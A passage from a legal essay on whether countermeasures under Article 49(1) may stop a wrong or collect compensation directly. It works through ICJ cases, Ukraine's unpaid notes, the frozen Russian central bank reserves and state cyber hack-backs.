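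The policy argument survives in part, because the injured state may be mistaken. This fear of private justice counts more heavily against taking compensation than against halting harm. If B only withholds the $50 million and has accused the wrong state, it can pay late, and A has not had to concede anything in the meantime. If B takes the money as compensation, it has decided both that A is liable and how much A owes. Stopping an attack requires fewer such judgments. B may be wrong about who is behind the server, but its analysts can observe the server's role in the attack, and B does not have to set an amount.

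### Coercion and the frozen account

Dias's first structural argument for direct action is that countermeasures are already coercive. She sees "little difference between coercing a state to do something by direct or indirect action". By this reasoning, if the law lets an injured state coerce the wrongdoer by withholding money, it should also allow coercion by disabling a server.

Paddeu agrees that countermeasures are coercive but reaches the opposite conclusion. By "coercive", she means that a measure presses a state to change its behaviour. Some direct action does this, but in its purest form direct action doesn't coerce A to do anything. If B disables the only server A has for the operation and A cannot replace it, the operation stops whatever A decides. Dias's sentence is sound where direct action leads A to do something, which is enough for the mixed reading, but it doesn't support a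 measure that makes A's conduct irrelevant.

Her argument that the line is hard to draw is better. An injured state, she writes, may restrict foreign assets to induce compliance or to stop their use in the wrongful act. Suppose that B freezes a bank account belonging to A's agency. The freeze pressures A by costing it money until it complies. But if the agency uses that account to rent the servers for its attack, the same act, in the same legal form, will also stop the attack when the bills go unpaid.

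A strict reader could forbid this freeze because it ends the breach directly, but that would be hard to defend, since B could then freeze any of A's accounts except the one that pays for the attack. It is more natural to allow the freeze and treat its direct effect as incidental. The law of countermeasures already tolerates incidental effects on third parties, such as companies that lose business when a state suspends a trade agreement. But B can then likewise describe the shutdown of the server as pressure on A that also happens to stop the attack.

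Proposals about Russian state assets show the overlap. The New Lines Institute (2023) recommended that governments transfer these assets to a common fund and pay compensation later. It described the immediate gain as "maximizing leverage", which could influence the outcome of the war. Taking control of the money would bring Ukraine closer to being paid and also put pressure on Russia.

### When pressure does not work

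Dias also argues that direct action is "sometimes, the only way to get another state to comply". The World Refugee & Migration Council (2022) similarly argued for using Russian assets because Russia owed Ukraine full reparation and there was "no real prospect" that it would pay, which left its frozen property abroad as the only realistic source of compensation. An opinion article in The Moscow Times, *Here's Why Europe Should Donate Frozen Russian Assets to Ukraine Right Now* (2025), added that keeping the assets frozen gave Europe little leverage because Moscow did not expect to get them back.

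Not everyone accepts the premise that pressure on Russia will fail. Criddle, in *Turning Sanctions into Reparations* (2023), proposed that the United States and its allies combine asset freezes with limits on trade and investment to compel Russia to pay. But if pressure will fail, the mixed reading faces a difficulty, because it requires B to be seeking A's compliance. The surer B is that A will not comply, the less plausibly it can claim that it took the money to induce compliance. Futility is instead a reason to adopt the broad reading, which lets the injured state obtain the remedy for itself. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quoted a legal statement with reference to Russia that comes close to this position. The statement describes countermeasures as inducing the offender to compensate its victims, "including to effectuate that compensation" with the offender's assets.

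Paddeu would instead address the same problem by changing the rules. She finds it "most unsatisfactory" that international law has no effective way to compensate Ukraine without some form of Russian consent. But the Articles also have to work in ordinary disputes, where states disagree about who broke the law and neither side may be blameless. Where a state is manifestly committing aggression, the reasons for allowing only inducement may not hold, and states could agree to permit what she calls "compensatory" countermeasures. She points out that the law of treaties already treats aggressors differently, since a treaty procured through aggression is not valid. Such a change would need broad support, and she doubts that a few powerful states acting alone would get it.

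Commentators on Russian assets have developed the argument from futility for compensation debts, but it is most persuasive where the harm is continuing and irreparable. A state that cannot collect compensation today loses less by waiting, because the money is still worth having ten years later, whereas B cannot recover a patient who dies while it waits for pressure to work.

A related argument is that stopping the harm directly may do less damage. Pressure strong enough to change a government's mind may hurt many people who had no part in its decision, while disabling a single server may do A almost no harm. In *Countermeasures*, the commission cited a 1997 warning from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which distinguished pressure on a "governing elite" from the suffering that sanctions inflict on the most vulnerable. The commission also thought that countermeasures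 are more likely to be necessary and proportionate when they concern the same obligation as the breach or a closely related one. Interfering with the computer that is attacking B's computers would fit that description better than withholding a debt.

A strict reader can answer that Article 51 already rules out excessive pressure, and that a mild measure can still have the wrong purpose. In 2009, WTO arbitrators in a dispute over American cotton subsidies treated inducing compliance as the only legitimate purpose of countermeasures under Article 49, and proportionality as a separate rule about their level. The comparison of damage is a good reason for states to permit direct action, but it can't show that the Articles already permit it.

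### Aim, likely effect or design

All of these arguments depend on how one determines a measure's purpose. One could judge this by what the injured state was trying to achieve, what the measure was likely to achieve, or how the measure was designed.

The words "in order to" refer to the injured state's aim, but tribunals do not simply accept the state's own account of it. In 2011 the International Court of Justice considered a dispute between Greece and what was then the Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia. Greece had breached an agreement between them by objecting to Macedonia's admission to NATO in 2008, and it defended the objection partly as a countermeasure. The court found that Macedonia had also breached the agreement, by using a symbol called the Sun of Vergina, but had stopped in 2004. As White explains the judgment, Greece could not have been acting to end a breach that had ended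 four years earlier. The court could therefore reject the claim on the dates alone, without asking what Greek officials intended.

The commission's commentary also uses the phrase "objective standard" in a sentence that includes the purpose clause. It explains the standard only in relation to whether a breach has occurred, so it doesn't settle how to prove purpose. But together with the court's approach, it suggests that B would need outward evidence of its purpose, such as a demand that A stop and make reparation, and an offer to restore the server once A did so.

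A countermeasure's likely effect is not enough to determine whether it is lawful. If a countermeasure were lawful only when it would probably succeed, the most stubborn wrongdoers would be the best protected. The commission wrote that countermeasures should end "if they are effective in inducing" compliance, which allows for lawful countermeasures that fail. Still, the chance of success is evidence of purpose, because if B knows that a measure cannot influence A at all, B probably took it for some other reason. Feng quotes Paddeu as saying that proportionality creates "a functional connection between the ends and the means of countermeasures", and a measure that could not conceivably influence A would lack that connection.

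Paddeu's stick and carrot amount to a test of a measure's design, namely whether it imposes a burden and whether compliance will lift that burden. Design is easier to check than motive, and a government can take it into account when planning a measure. Applied strictly, the test would exclude confiscation and erasure but could allow a shutdown that B has offered to reverse. One weakness is that a state can add a formal offer to almost any measure.

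Mixed motives are harder to deal with than false ones. If B disables the server during the attack, its main aim will nearly always be to save its patients, even if it also wants A to give up and pay. Dias requires that direct action "seek to induce compliance", but does not say whether this must be the main aim. If any genuine wish for compliance is enough, the condition is easy to satisfy, since an injured state almost always wants reparation too. If inducement has to be the main aim, B loses its justification when the emergency is gravest and it has the least time to think about A's future conduct. The mixed reading works only in the more lenient version, which differs little in practice from the broad reading while the breach continues.

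Thwarting a breach can also give the wrongdoing state reasons to stop. A has to spend money and time to replace what it lost, may have exposed its methods, and has learned that B can find its servers. An operation that keeps failing is also hardly worth continuing. These considerations could affect A's decision, but they mostly concern cessation. Once the hospitals are working again, A has no more reason than before to pay for the damage, and B may have a weaker case for urgent help from other states.

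How far thwarting an attack counts as inducement depends on what A can still do afterwards. If A can restart the attack, the shutdown leaves the decision with A and gives it a reason to stop. A permanent and complete shutdown leaves A nothing to decide about the attack. Oddly, this means B's lawyers can more easily describe the operation as an inducement when it is less successful.

### The debt and the server

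Applying the remaining conditions to withholding the $50 million and to disabling the server shows the effect of these readings most clearly. In both cases, B has correctly identified A as the wrongdoer and has already demanded that A stop.

B can announce that it will withhold the payment and offer to negotiate, and the announcement may itself induce A to comply. B needs the exception for urgent countermeasures only if the payment is due that day. If B plans to act against the server, however, a warning would let A continue the attack from another machine while patients are in danger. This is a strong case for the exception, because B could not preserve its right to have the attack stop if it gave notice first.

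**Proportionality.** A temporary loss of $50 million is unlikely to be excessive under Article 51 when A is shutting down hospitals. Losing one server is a smaller harm still if the server only runs the attack, so proportionality depends largely on what else it runs. Dias thinks that B's countermeasure may affect private equipment that A uses for the wrongful operation, and that B is not responsible for incidental effects on private parties as long as it respects the absolute prohibitions in Article 50. B may not knowingly cut off patients in A to protect its own patients.

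If A stops the attack and the dispute goes before a court that can bind both states, B must suspend its countermeasure and release the debt payment, provided A takes part in good faith. The same rule produces an odd result for the server. B stopped the attack by disabling the server, so if such a court has the case, B would seem to have to switch it back on. If the attack then resumes, B can disable the server again. A defender of direct action would say that a breach has not "ceased" while the wrongdoing state would continue it if it could. This reading is sensible, but a defender who adopts it can no longer argue that B brought about cessation by its own act. In practice, B can avoid the problem by removing the attack software before it restores access.

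**Termination.** Once A has stopped the attack and made reparation, B must pay the debt. It must also restore the server if it disabled the server without destroying it. B may want to leave the server off after the attack ends but before A pays reparation. The shutdown, which began as direct action, then no longer prevents any harm and only puts pressure on A to pay.

The choice of reading therefore matters in a fairly narrow set of cases. The table applies the three readings to variations on the shutdown, assuming that B meets any condition the row does not mention.

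| Circumstances in which B disables the server | Strict reading | Mixed reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is under way, and B offers to restore the server once A stops and makes reparation | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The attack is under way, and B wants only to end the immediate harm | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| The attack is over, and B keeps the server off until A makes reparation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
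| The shutdown would endanger patients in A | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| The server is in a third state that has done nothing wrong, and the shutdown breaches an obligation to that state | Not excused | Not excused | Not excused |
| B is mistaken, and A has breached no obligation | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Under the strict reading, B may disable the server to press for reparation the day after the attack ends, when the shutdown saves nobody, but not the day before, which is an awkward result. B could also avoid the restriction. A owes reparation for the damage it has already done even while the attack continues, so B could disable the server during the attack and state that it is pressing for payment. To prevent this, a strict reader would have to insist that B's real or main purpose was to end the attack, and a tribunal would then have to count the measure's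 success in ending the attack against B.

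## Disputes in which states carried out the remedy themselves

Courts have seldom had to choose between the three readings, partly because states that carry out a remedy themselves rarely call it a countermeasure. Britain defended its minesweeping in Albanian waters as self-help, and Slovakia defended the diversion of the Danube mainly under the law of treaties. Ukraine did call its refusal to repay Russia a countermeasure, but English judges held that the doctrine was no defence to a claim in contract.

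### Pan Am and Air France

In the air services dispute of 1978, France refused to let Pan Am change to a different size of aircraft in London. The dispute is a useful baseline because the American response could not have given Pan Am that right. On 3 May French police surrounded the second aircraft when it landed at Orly in Paris, and the captain had to fly back to London with his passengers still on board. The American Civil Aeronautics Board then ordered a halt to Air France's Los Angeles flights, to begin on 12 July and last as long as France kept Pan Am's service out.

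The two governments signed an agreement to arbitrate the day before the order was due to start, and it never took effect. The tribunal later held that Pan Am had been entitled to change aircraft and that the United States had been entitled to respond as it did. The United States was only applying pressure, which is permitted under all three readings.

The arbitrators described the purpose of countermeasures more loosely than the drafters of Article 49 later did. Dias quotes their statement that an injured state may "affirm its rights through 'counter-measures'". This could support the broad reading, since a state that ends a breach by itself also affirms its rights. But the arbitrators went on to describe the aim as restoring equality between the parties and encouraging them to keep negotiating. That fits the narrow reading better, because a measure can encourage negotiation only if it leaves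 the other side something to decide.

The arbitrators also considered whether the United States had wanted to secure reciprocity, speed up a settlement, or set an example for other countries, and they doubted that the officials concerned had drawn such fine distinctions. They upheld the response anyway. This gives some support to a state with mixed motives, although every motive the arbitrators considered works by influencing the other side's decisions.

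### Britain sweeps the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, a strait that runs partly through Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain announced that it would sweep the channel. Albania replied that it would treat any sweep of its territorial waters without its consent as a violation of its sovereignty. On 12 and 13 November British minesweepers swept the channel anyway, protected by a large force of warships, and cut twenty-two mines.

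Britain argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before Albania or whoever had laid them could remove them, and presented this as a special case of a right to intervene. It also defended the sweep as self-protection or self-help, but did not plead that it was a reprisal.

The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments in 1949. It regarded the supposed right of intervention as "the manifestation of a policy of force" and thought only the most powerful states would be able to use it. It answered the plea of self-help by saying that independent states must respect each other's territory. The judges unanimously held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty, although a majority also held Albania responsible for the explosions because it must have known of the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court treated Albania's failure to do its duty after the explosions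 only as an extenuating circumstance for Britain. The only remedy it gave Albania was a declaration that Britain had acted unlawfully.

The Corfu Channel judgment weighs more heavily against direct action than any other. Britain had suffered a grave wrong, the mines were a real danger to shipping, and the sweep removed them without Albania having to do anything. The court also found that the British fleet was not there to put political pressure on Albania. On that finding, the operation would fail both the mixed and the strict readings, because Britain was not trying to induce anyone to comply.

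Still, the judges did not consider whether the sweep was a lawful countermeasure. If they had, they might have rejected it because of the warships alone, since countermeasures may not involve force. An act found to violate sovereignty might also still be excusable. Britain claimed a general right of self-help, without the conditions that the Articles now attach. A state that shut down a server remotely and temporarily, after making a demand of a state whose responsibility was clear, would be claiming a narrower right.

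Even so, the court's concern about territory applies more to the server than to a debt. B would be acting inside A without A's consent, based on its own view of the facts. The urgency of the sweep didn't persuade the judges either, perhaps because ships could stay out of the channel while Britain pursued its claim, whereas B can't as easily move its patients out of reach of the attack.

In December 1949 the court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000, and Albania refused. Britain, France and the United States controlled gold that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943 and that an arbitrator later found to be Albania's. In 1951 the three governments agreed to give Britain the gold in part payment of the judgment unless Italy or Albania took the matter to the court, and Italy did so.

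Gerald Fitzmaurice, appearing for Britain, argued that states have a limited right to enforce the court's decisions themselves. The court never ruled on this, because in 1954 it declined to decide the claim to the gold in Albania's absence. Paparinskis (2024), in *Discussion on compensation under international law*, an address to European government lawyers, doubts that states adopted Fitzmaurice's argument in later practice. Britain had first tried to take the gold as compensation, but keeping it from Albania ended up serving only as pressure, until in the 1990s Albania agreed to pay $2 million and Britain agreed to the gold's release.

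### Czechoslovakia diverts the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, with power stations at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. In 1989 Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros and then abandoned it, citing environmental dangers. Czechoslovakia had largely finished its own part, but the plan relied on a dam in Hungary to send water to Gabčíkovo. Czechoslovakia therefore designed a substitute, called Variant C, that it could build entirely on its own territory at Čunovo. In October 1992 it closed the river there and diverted between 80 and 90 percent of the Danube's flow into the canal that fed the Gabčíkovo power station.

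Czechoslovakia could not make Hungary build anything, so it built a version of the missing dam itself and obtained much of the electricity and improved navigation that the treaty had promised. This is the closest example in the case law to what Paddeu calls substitute performance.

Slovakia, which inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split, relied mainly on a principle of "approximate application", under which one party may apply a treaty as closely as possible when the other's conduct makes literal application impossible. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice left open whether such a principle exists. It held that a project Czechoslovakia ran alone and for its own benefit was in any case too far from the joint project the treaty called for.

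Slovakia also argued that an injured state must limit its own losses. The court answered that this duty might affect how much compensation a state can claim, but could not justify an otherwise wrongful act. By the same reasoning, B cannot defend an intrusion into A's server just by showing that it reduced the damage to the hospitals. B needs a legal ground, such as a valid countermeasure.

Slovakia called the diversion a countermeasure only as an alternative argument. The court found that it met several conditions: it responded to a wrongful act by Hungary, it was aimed at Hungary, and Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume the work. But the court found the diversion disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Hungarian bank.

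Having reached that conclusion, the court wrote that it did not need to rule on one further condition, that the purpose of a countermeasure must be to induce the wrongdoing state to comply. It did not hold that Czechoslovakia had the wrong purpose, or that a state may perform a treaty in its partner's place.

The judgment gives each side some support. If direct action were plainly unlawful, the court could simply have rejected the diversion on that ground, but it did not. However, courts often decide cases on the ground that needs the least argument, and this court still described inducement as a condition. It rejected the diversion because of its scale, holding that Hungary's acceptance of a diversion as part of the joint project did not authorise a unilateral one "of this magnitude". A smaller diversion might have passed the proportionality test, and the court would then have had to decide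 what "induce" means.

In a dissenting opinion published by the International Court of Justice (1997), Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin thought that Czechoslovakia was fully entitled to operate Variant C as a countermeasure for as long as Hungary persisted in its violations. He explained that Slovakia had not developed this argument because calling an act a countermeasure concedes that the act, viewed alone, is wrongful, and Slovakia did not think Variant C was wrongful at all.

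How the three readings apply depends on which effect of the dam is considered. The dam supplied Gabčíkovo with water, which was direct action. It also took that water from Hungary, giving it a strong reason to return to the project, and Slovakia described the arrangement as temporary and reversible. On the strict reading, Hungary's loss of water could count as pressure to comply, but the dam was clearly useful to Czechoslovakia whether or not Hungary returned. Czechoslovakia's repeated requests to Hungary are good evidence that it still wanted compliance, which matters on the mixed reading but not on the broad one.

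The court told the two states to negotiate how to bring the dam into a joint regime, rather than ordering Slovakia to pull it down, and Slovakia still operates it. A state that builds its own remedy may lose the case and keep most of what it built, so courts have a fair reason to be wary of direct action with lasting effects. This concern is weaker when the action can be reversed, as with a server that B can switch back on.

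### Ukraine's unpaid notes

The remaining disputes are about taking reparation. In December 2013, Viktor Yanukovych's government in Ukraine borrowed $3 billion from Russia by issuing notes under English law. Within months, Yanukovych fled and Russia seized Crimea. Ukraine did not pay when the notes fell due in December 2015. Law Debenture, the trustee for the notes, sued in London at Russia's request.

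Ukraine argued, among other defences, that Russia had forced it into the loan by threats, which English law calls duress, and that it could refuse payment as a countermeasure against Russian aggression. The High Court gave judgment for the trustee in 2017 without a full trial. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the appeal, the Court of Appeal then found only the duress defence arguable.

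In *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023), the UK Supreme Court judges agreed that the part of Ukraine's defence based on threats of force should go to trial. They rejected its countermeasures argument because the doctrine governs relations between states under international law and does not give a debtor a defence to a contract claim in an English court. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains that Ukraine had to remove the argument from its pleadings.

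The ruling therefore does not settle which of the three readings is correct. The judges did not decide whether Russia's conduct would justify non-payment between the two states, or whether the purpose of non-payment had to be pressure. The ruling does show a practical limit on financial countermeasures. If B owes A $50 million under a treaty, B can argue before an international tribunal that withholding payment is a countermeasure, but if B borrowed the money under English law, that argument may not help it in the court that hears the claim.

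Dias cites the 2017 judgment as her example of direct action by refusing to pay. That classification depends on what Ukraine meant to do with the money. In ICLR's law report, *The Law Debenture Trust Corpn plc v Ukraine* (2023), the issue is whether Ukraine could argue that it had "withheld" payment under the doctrine of countermeasures. Withholding is pressure, as with B's $50 million. Ukraine would be taking direct action only if it treated the debt as cancelled and reduced its claim for war damage by the same amount. From outside, the two look identical for years because the creditor goes unpaid either way, and they differ only once the wrongdoer complies and asks to be paid.

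### Russia's frozen reserves

Far more money is at stake in the reserves of Russia's central bank. Ukrinform's *European Council conclusions on Ukraine* puts the amount frozen in the EU at €210 billion. Most of it is with Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds and settles securities. The EU's members are not the victims of the invasion, and lawyers disagree about whether such states may take countermeasures. The question of what countermeasures may be used for arises only if these states may take them.

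The question also arises only if freezing or confiscating the reserves would breach an obligation to Russia. States generally give foreign central banks immunity from seizure. In 2023 the *European Journal of International Law* published opposing articles in which Moiseienko called the freeze legal and van der Horst called it "Illegal, Unless" a justification applies. Paparinskis leans towards the view that immunity protects only against courts, and so doesn't cover a freeze by a government or legislature. But he finds it harder to dismiss the wider claim that state property is inviolable no matter who interferes with it. Confiscation can breach other rules too. In 2023 the International Court of Justice held that American courts had violated a treaty by ordering the seizure of Iranian companies' property.

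If a freeze does need an excuse, it fits Article 49 closely. The European Council (2025), made up of the EU's heads of state and government, restated its position that the assets should stay immobilised until Russia ends the war and compensates Ukraine. These conditions are cessation and reparation, and Russia can recover its money by meeting them.

A loan based on the assets is harder to classify. Under the proposed "Reparations Loan", the EU would borrow the cash that builds up at Euroclear as Russia's investments mature and lend it to Ukraine. Russia would keep its claim against Euroclear. Ukraine would repay the EU only after receiving reparations from Russia, and the EU would then repay Euroclear. Agence Europe's *Twenty-six EU leaders task European Commission with presenting “options” to guarantee financing* describes the plan, as of October 2025, as using the assets without confiscating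 them.

Formally, Russia's position is the same as under a freeze, since it gets its money back if it complies. Paparinskis supports this view, arguing that it does not matter who possesses the assets during a countermeasure as long as the state taking it can later reverse it. Conditional pledges and waivers might help it do so. A strict reader could accept the loan on those terms if a solvent party guarantees that the money will be available. But if Russia never pays, Ukraine owes nothing, and the EU has to cover the loss itself or cancel Russia's claim, which would amount to transferring Russia's assets.

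An outright transfer gives Ukraine the money and ends Russia's right to it. Here the lawyers divide:

- Laurence Tribe of Harvard and, in a public letter of 2024, a group that included Harold Koh and Philippe Sands have argued that states may transfer the assets to Ukraine as a countermeasure.
- Paddeu rejects that as substitute performance. Ingrid Brunk, an American specialist on state immunity, has objected that a confiscation is not reversible.
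- Philippa Webb, in a study for the European Parliament, put more weight on a different route. She argued that immunity should not apply where an international court orders enforcement against a state's assets. Paparinskis calls this "a creative claim" and asks for evidence that states have accepted it.
- Tom Ruys has made what Paparinskis considers the best case about the wider costs of letting countermeasures override immunity.

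Supporters of a transfer can argue that the states concerned would still be pressing Russia to pay the rest of what it owes. B has no such argument when the $50 million covers its whole loss. By early 2025, the World Bank and its partners had put the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at more than $500 billion, over twice the value of the reserves in the EU, so Russia would still owe most of the bill after a transfer. But the states would have used up their main means of pressure.

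| Measure | What happens to Russia's right to the money | Strict reading | Mixed reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the assets until Russia complies | It continues, but Russia cannot use the money | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lend the cash to Ukraine and guarantee Russia's claim | It continues and depends on the guarantee | Allowed if the aim is still to make Russia comply | Allowed if compliance is also an aim | Allowed |
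| Transfer the assets to Ukraine as compensation | It ends | Not allowed | Allowed only if it also presses Russia to comply | Allowed |

The table covers only purpose. Even on the broad reading, a transfer must meet the requirement that countermeasures be temporary. Supporters can argue that the transferring states are suspending their duty to respect Russia's immunity and will resume it later, and that Russia receives credit against its debt. The credit addresses the objection that Russia pays twice, but it does not make the transfer temporary.

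Paparinskis recalls that Britain held gold belonging to the Baltic states when the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. Under a later agreement with Moscow, Britain used the gold to compensate British subjects for Soviet seizures of their property. When the Baltic states regained independence, they asked for the gold back, and John Major's government repaid them. This is a poor precedent for direct action against a wrongdoer because the Soviet Union agreed to the arrangement and the gold was not Soviet. It better illustrates the risk that such a transfer will not be final, since a later government had to undo one that everyone involved had treated as closed.

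### What the EU and the G7 had decided by late 2026

In June 2024, the G7 countries chose the most cautious form of lending. They agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and to service the debt with profits from the frozen assets. The EU maintains that these profits belong to Euroclear, so in its view the scheme takes nothing Russia owns and does not need to be justified as a countermeasure.

In December 2025 the EU made two decisions about the frozen Russian central bank assets. One, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), made the freeze more lasting. Previously all members had to agree to renew it every six months, so a single government could have released the money by refusing. The freeze can now continue for as long as the economic risks do, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*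 (2026). Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) calls it temporary but "possibly indefinitely" so.

The regulation rests on an emergency power for dealing with economic difficulties inside the EU, which suggests self-protection, whereas the leaders speak of making Russia stop and pay. This mismatch is a small problem because, although the choice of a power under EU law does not determine the purpose under international law, Russia's lawyers could cite the regulation as evidence that the EU did not aim to induce compliance. The EU's legal position would be safer if it released the assets when Russia complied, even if some economic risk remained. Russia's central bank challenged the regulation in the EU's General Court on 27 February 2026. Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026) reports the bank's claim that the regulation also denies it judicial protection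 of its rights.

A week after adopting the regulation, EU leaders failed to agree on the Reparations Loan. They decided instead that the EU would borrow €90 billion on the markets and lend it to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027. According to OSW's *A bitter compromise over EU's financial assistance to Ukraine* (2025), this was meant to meet two thirds of Ukraine's external needs, with G7 partners other than the United States covering the rest. The European Council asked for work on the Reparations Loan to continue. It also reserved a right to use the Russian assets to repay the €90 billion, "in full accordance with EU and international law", but did not explain what international law would permit.

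In August 2026, Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked the EU to reopen the debate over the frozen Russian assets, after Belgium had blocked the earlier plan (Meduza, *Four EU countries push Brussels to reopen the frozen Russian assets debate*, 2026). In November, the European Commission proposed another loan funded by borrowing, this time of €45 billion. The EU's ambassador in Kyiv said that bringing the Russian assets into the simultaneous talks on the EU budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, 2026).

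That loan also ran into trouble at a summit that ended on 27 November, where 24 of the 27 members supported it but the guarantee behind it needed all 27. Eyal (2026), in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, writes that the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, refused to call it a loan because Ukraine would repay it only if Russia paid reparations, which he said would never happen. The leaders were to discuss the loan again in mid-December.

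By the start of December 2026, the EU had frozen the reserves, and the G7 had made loans backed by the profits on them. The EU had neither lent the reserves to Ukraine nor transferred them. This is consistent with the strict reading, but it is weak evidence that governments accept that reading as law, because a government could believe a transfer lawful and still hold back for other reasons. Belgium feared having to repay Russia if a court ruled against the scheme, and others worried that foreign investors would lose confidence in the euro.

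### From compensation to halting harm

If a court approved a transfer of the Russian reserves, B could cite the ruling to defend shutting down A's server, though how much it helped would depend on the court's reasons. Article 49(1) covers cessation and reparation in the same words, so if "induce" is broad enough to let a state collect compensation itself, it is also broad enough to let a state end a breach itself. The shutdown would be easier to defend than the transfer, because B can reverse it.

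But much of the argument for a transfer rests on features that B's case lacks. In November 2022 the UN General Assembly called for Russia to bear the consequences of its aggression, including reparation. In December 2025 states signed a convention to set up a claims commission for Ukraine, so the acting states would not have to set the amount alone. B has only its own analysts' conclusion that A is behind the attack. If a court permitted a transfer because the wrong was manifest and an international body had assessed the debt, the ruling would give B little support.

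The inference is even weaker in the other direction. A court could let B disable the server for as long as the attack lasts but forbid it to keep the $50 million, because only the shutdown is temporary.

Location also favours compensation. A state that withholds a debt or seizes a bank balance usually acts at home, and even Czechoslovakia built its dam on its own soil. Britain, however, acted in Albanian waters, and B would be acting on a machine inside A. A government could therefore consistently approve the transfer of Russia's reserves and reject the shutdown, because only the transfer takes place within its own jurisdiction. B would have to meet this objection about territory and the limits on force even if every court accepted the broad reading of "induce".

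## Hacking back to stop a cyber operation

If B disables the server that controls A's attack, it is hacking back. The standard definition comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, written by a group of experts with support from a NATO research centre. Its glossary describes active cyber defence as "proactive measures outside the defended cyber infrastructure". A hack-back is one form of this, an operation against an identified source of malicious activity. Its purpose, according to the glossary as quoted in Lahmann's *"Hacking Back" by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity* (2020), is to stop the activity, limit its effects or gather technical evidence of who is responsible.

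An operation can fit this definition and still lack a permitted purpose under Article 49(1), because the definition concerns the effect on the malicious operation, while the article concerns the conduct of the state behind it. If B blocks A's government websites to make A call off the attack, that is a cyber countermeasure but not hacking back, because the websites are not the source of the attack.

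### From gathering evidence to destroying equipment

Hack-backs vary greatly in severity. Lahmann describes a German interior ministry plan with five stages, the first two of which are purely defensive. The third is gathering evidence, the fourth is deleting stolen data from the attacker's systems, and the fifth, a last resort, is destroying the attacker's servers. Disabling a server without damaging it falls between the last two in severity.

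| Hack-back | Pressure or direct action | Does it need a legal excuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Neither | Usually not, unless it amounts to a police search or causes damage |
| Deleting stolen data | Direct action | Probably |
| Disabling a control server | Direct action | Disputed if it causes no physical damage |
| Destroying equipment | Direct action | Yes, and a countermeasure will usually not be enough |

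A hack-back needs an excuse only if it breaches an obligation to the target state. According to *Responding to Hostile Cyber Operations* (Schmitt and Johnson 2021), the obligations most likely to matter are respect for sovereignty and the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Most of the uncertainty concerns sovereignty.

Copying evidence from a foreign server is the step least likely to be a breach. Jensen (2017) reports that most of the Manual's experts thought remotely taking data broke no rule of international law, though a few thought a severe enough case might. But if B's police search the server for a prosecution, they are enforcing B's law on A's territory, and under the Manual they need A's consent or a specific basis in international law.

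If gathering evidence did breach A's rights, B would struggle to defend it as a countermeasure. States usually look for this kind of evidence because they do not yet know who is responsible, and B can hardly be trying to induce compliance from a state it has not identified.

Deleting stolen data undoes part of the harm, though not reliably, since the thief may have made copies. Schmitt (2014), in *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations*, argues that destroying data can violate sovereignty even without physical damage. His example is the Shamoon virus, which erased thousands of hard drives at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. The theft may also have been lawful, because espionage as such does not violate international law. If A's agency only copied B's files, B has no breach to respond to, and deleting the copies could make B the first wrongdoer. According to Lahmann, German officials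 first considered this kind of deletion after foreign agents hacked the federal parliament's network in 2015, a hack that may have been only espionage.

Lawyers disagree about whether temporarily shutting down another state's server violates its sovereignty. If a violation requires physical damage or injury, B can switch off A's server without a legal justification. On a wider view, which Lahmann also reports, disrupting another state's communications infrastructure to more than a negligible degree is enough.

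Schmitt and Johnson suggest that B can reduce the risk by responding with an operation of the same kind and severity. If A's operation was serious enough to be a breach, B can answer it with a countermeasure. If it was not, B's response is probably not a breach either. This argument helps B only where the two operations are comparable. It also does not settle the question of purpose, because a response that would otherwise be a breach must still satisfy Article 49(1).

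Destroying equipment raises a further problem, because a countermeasure may not involve force, and Schmitt and Johnson treat a cyber operation as a use of force if it causes more than trivial physical damage. Tsagourias would let states answer low-level cyber force with forcible reprisals. Judge Bruno Simma suggested something similar in a separate opinion in the Oil Platforms case between Iran and the United States, but Schmitt and Johnson found no state that had publicly endorsed his suggestion. The meaning of "induce" therefore matters mainly for deleting data and disabling servers.

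### Rule 21 of the Tallinn Manual

Rule 21 restates the purpose clause of Article 49(1) for cyber operations. A state may take countermeasures, by cyber means or otherwise, only to induce the responsible state to comply with the legal obligations it owes the injured state. Because the rule keeps the word "induce", it also leaves unclear whether a countermeasure may halt the harm directly.

Deeks notes that the experts ruled out anticipatory countermeasures. They were more lenient about reversibility. Jensen reports that they would accept a countermeasure that deletes data, even if the loss prevents some activity after the countermeasure has ended. They could not agree on whether a state must choose the more reversible of two options. They agreed that B need not notify A in advance if the notice would make the countermeasure ineffective.

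All this makes hack-backs easier to carry out lawfully, but a state that may act without notice and delete data still needs a permitted purpose. Schmitt and Johnson address that point directly, though only in a parenthesis. They write that a countermeasure must aim to induce the responsible state to cease its operations, "which may include actions that shut down the hostile operation itself". They cite Article 49 and Rule 21, but neither provision mentions shutting anything down, and they don't explain how they derive that part from them.

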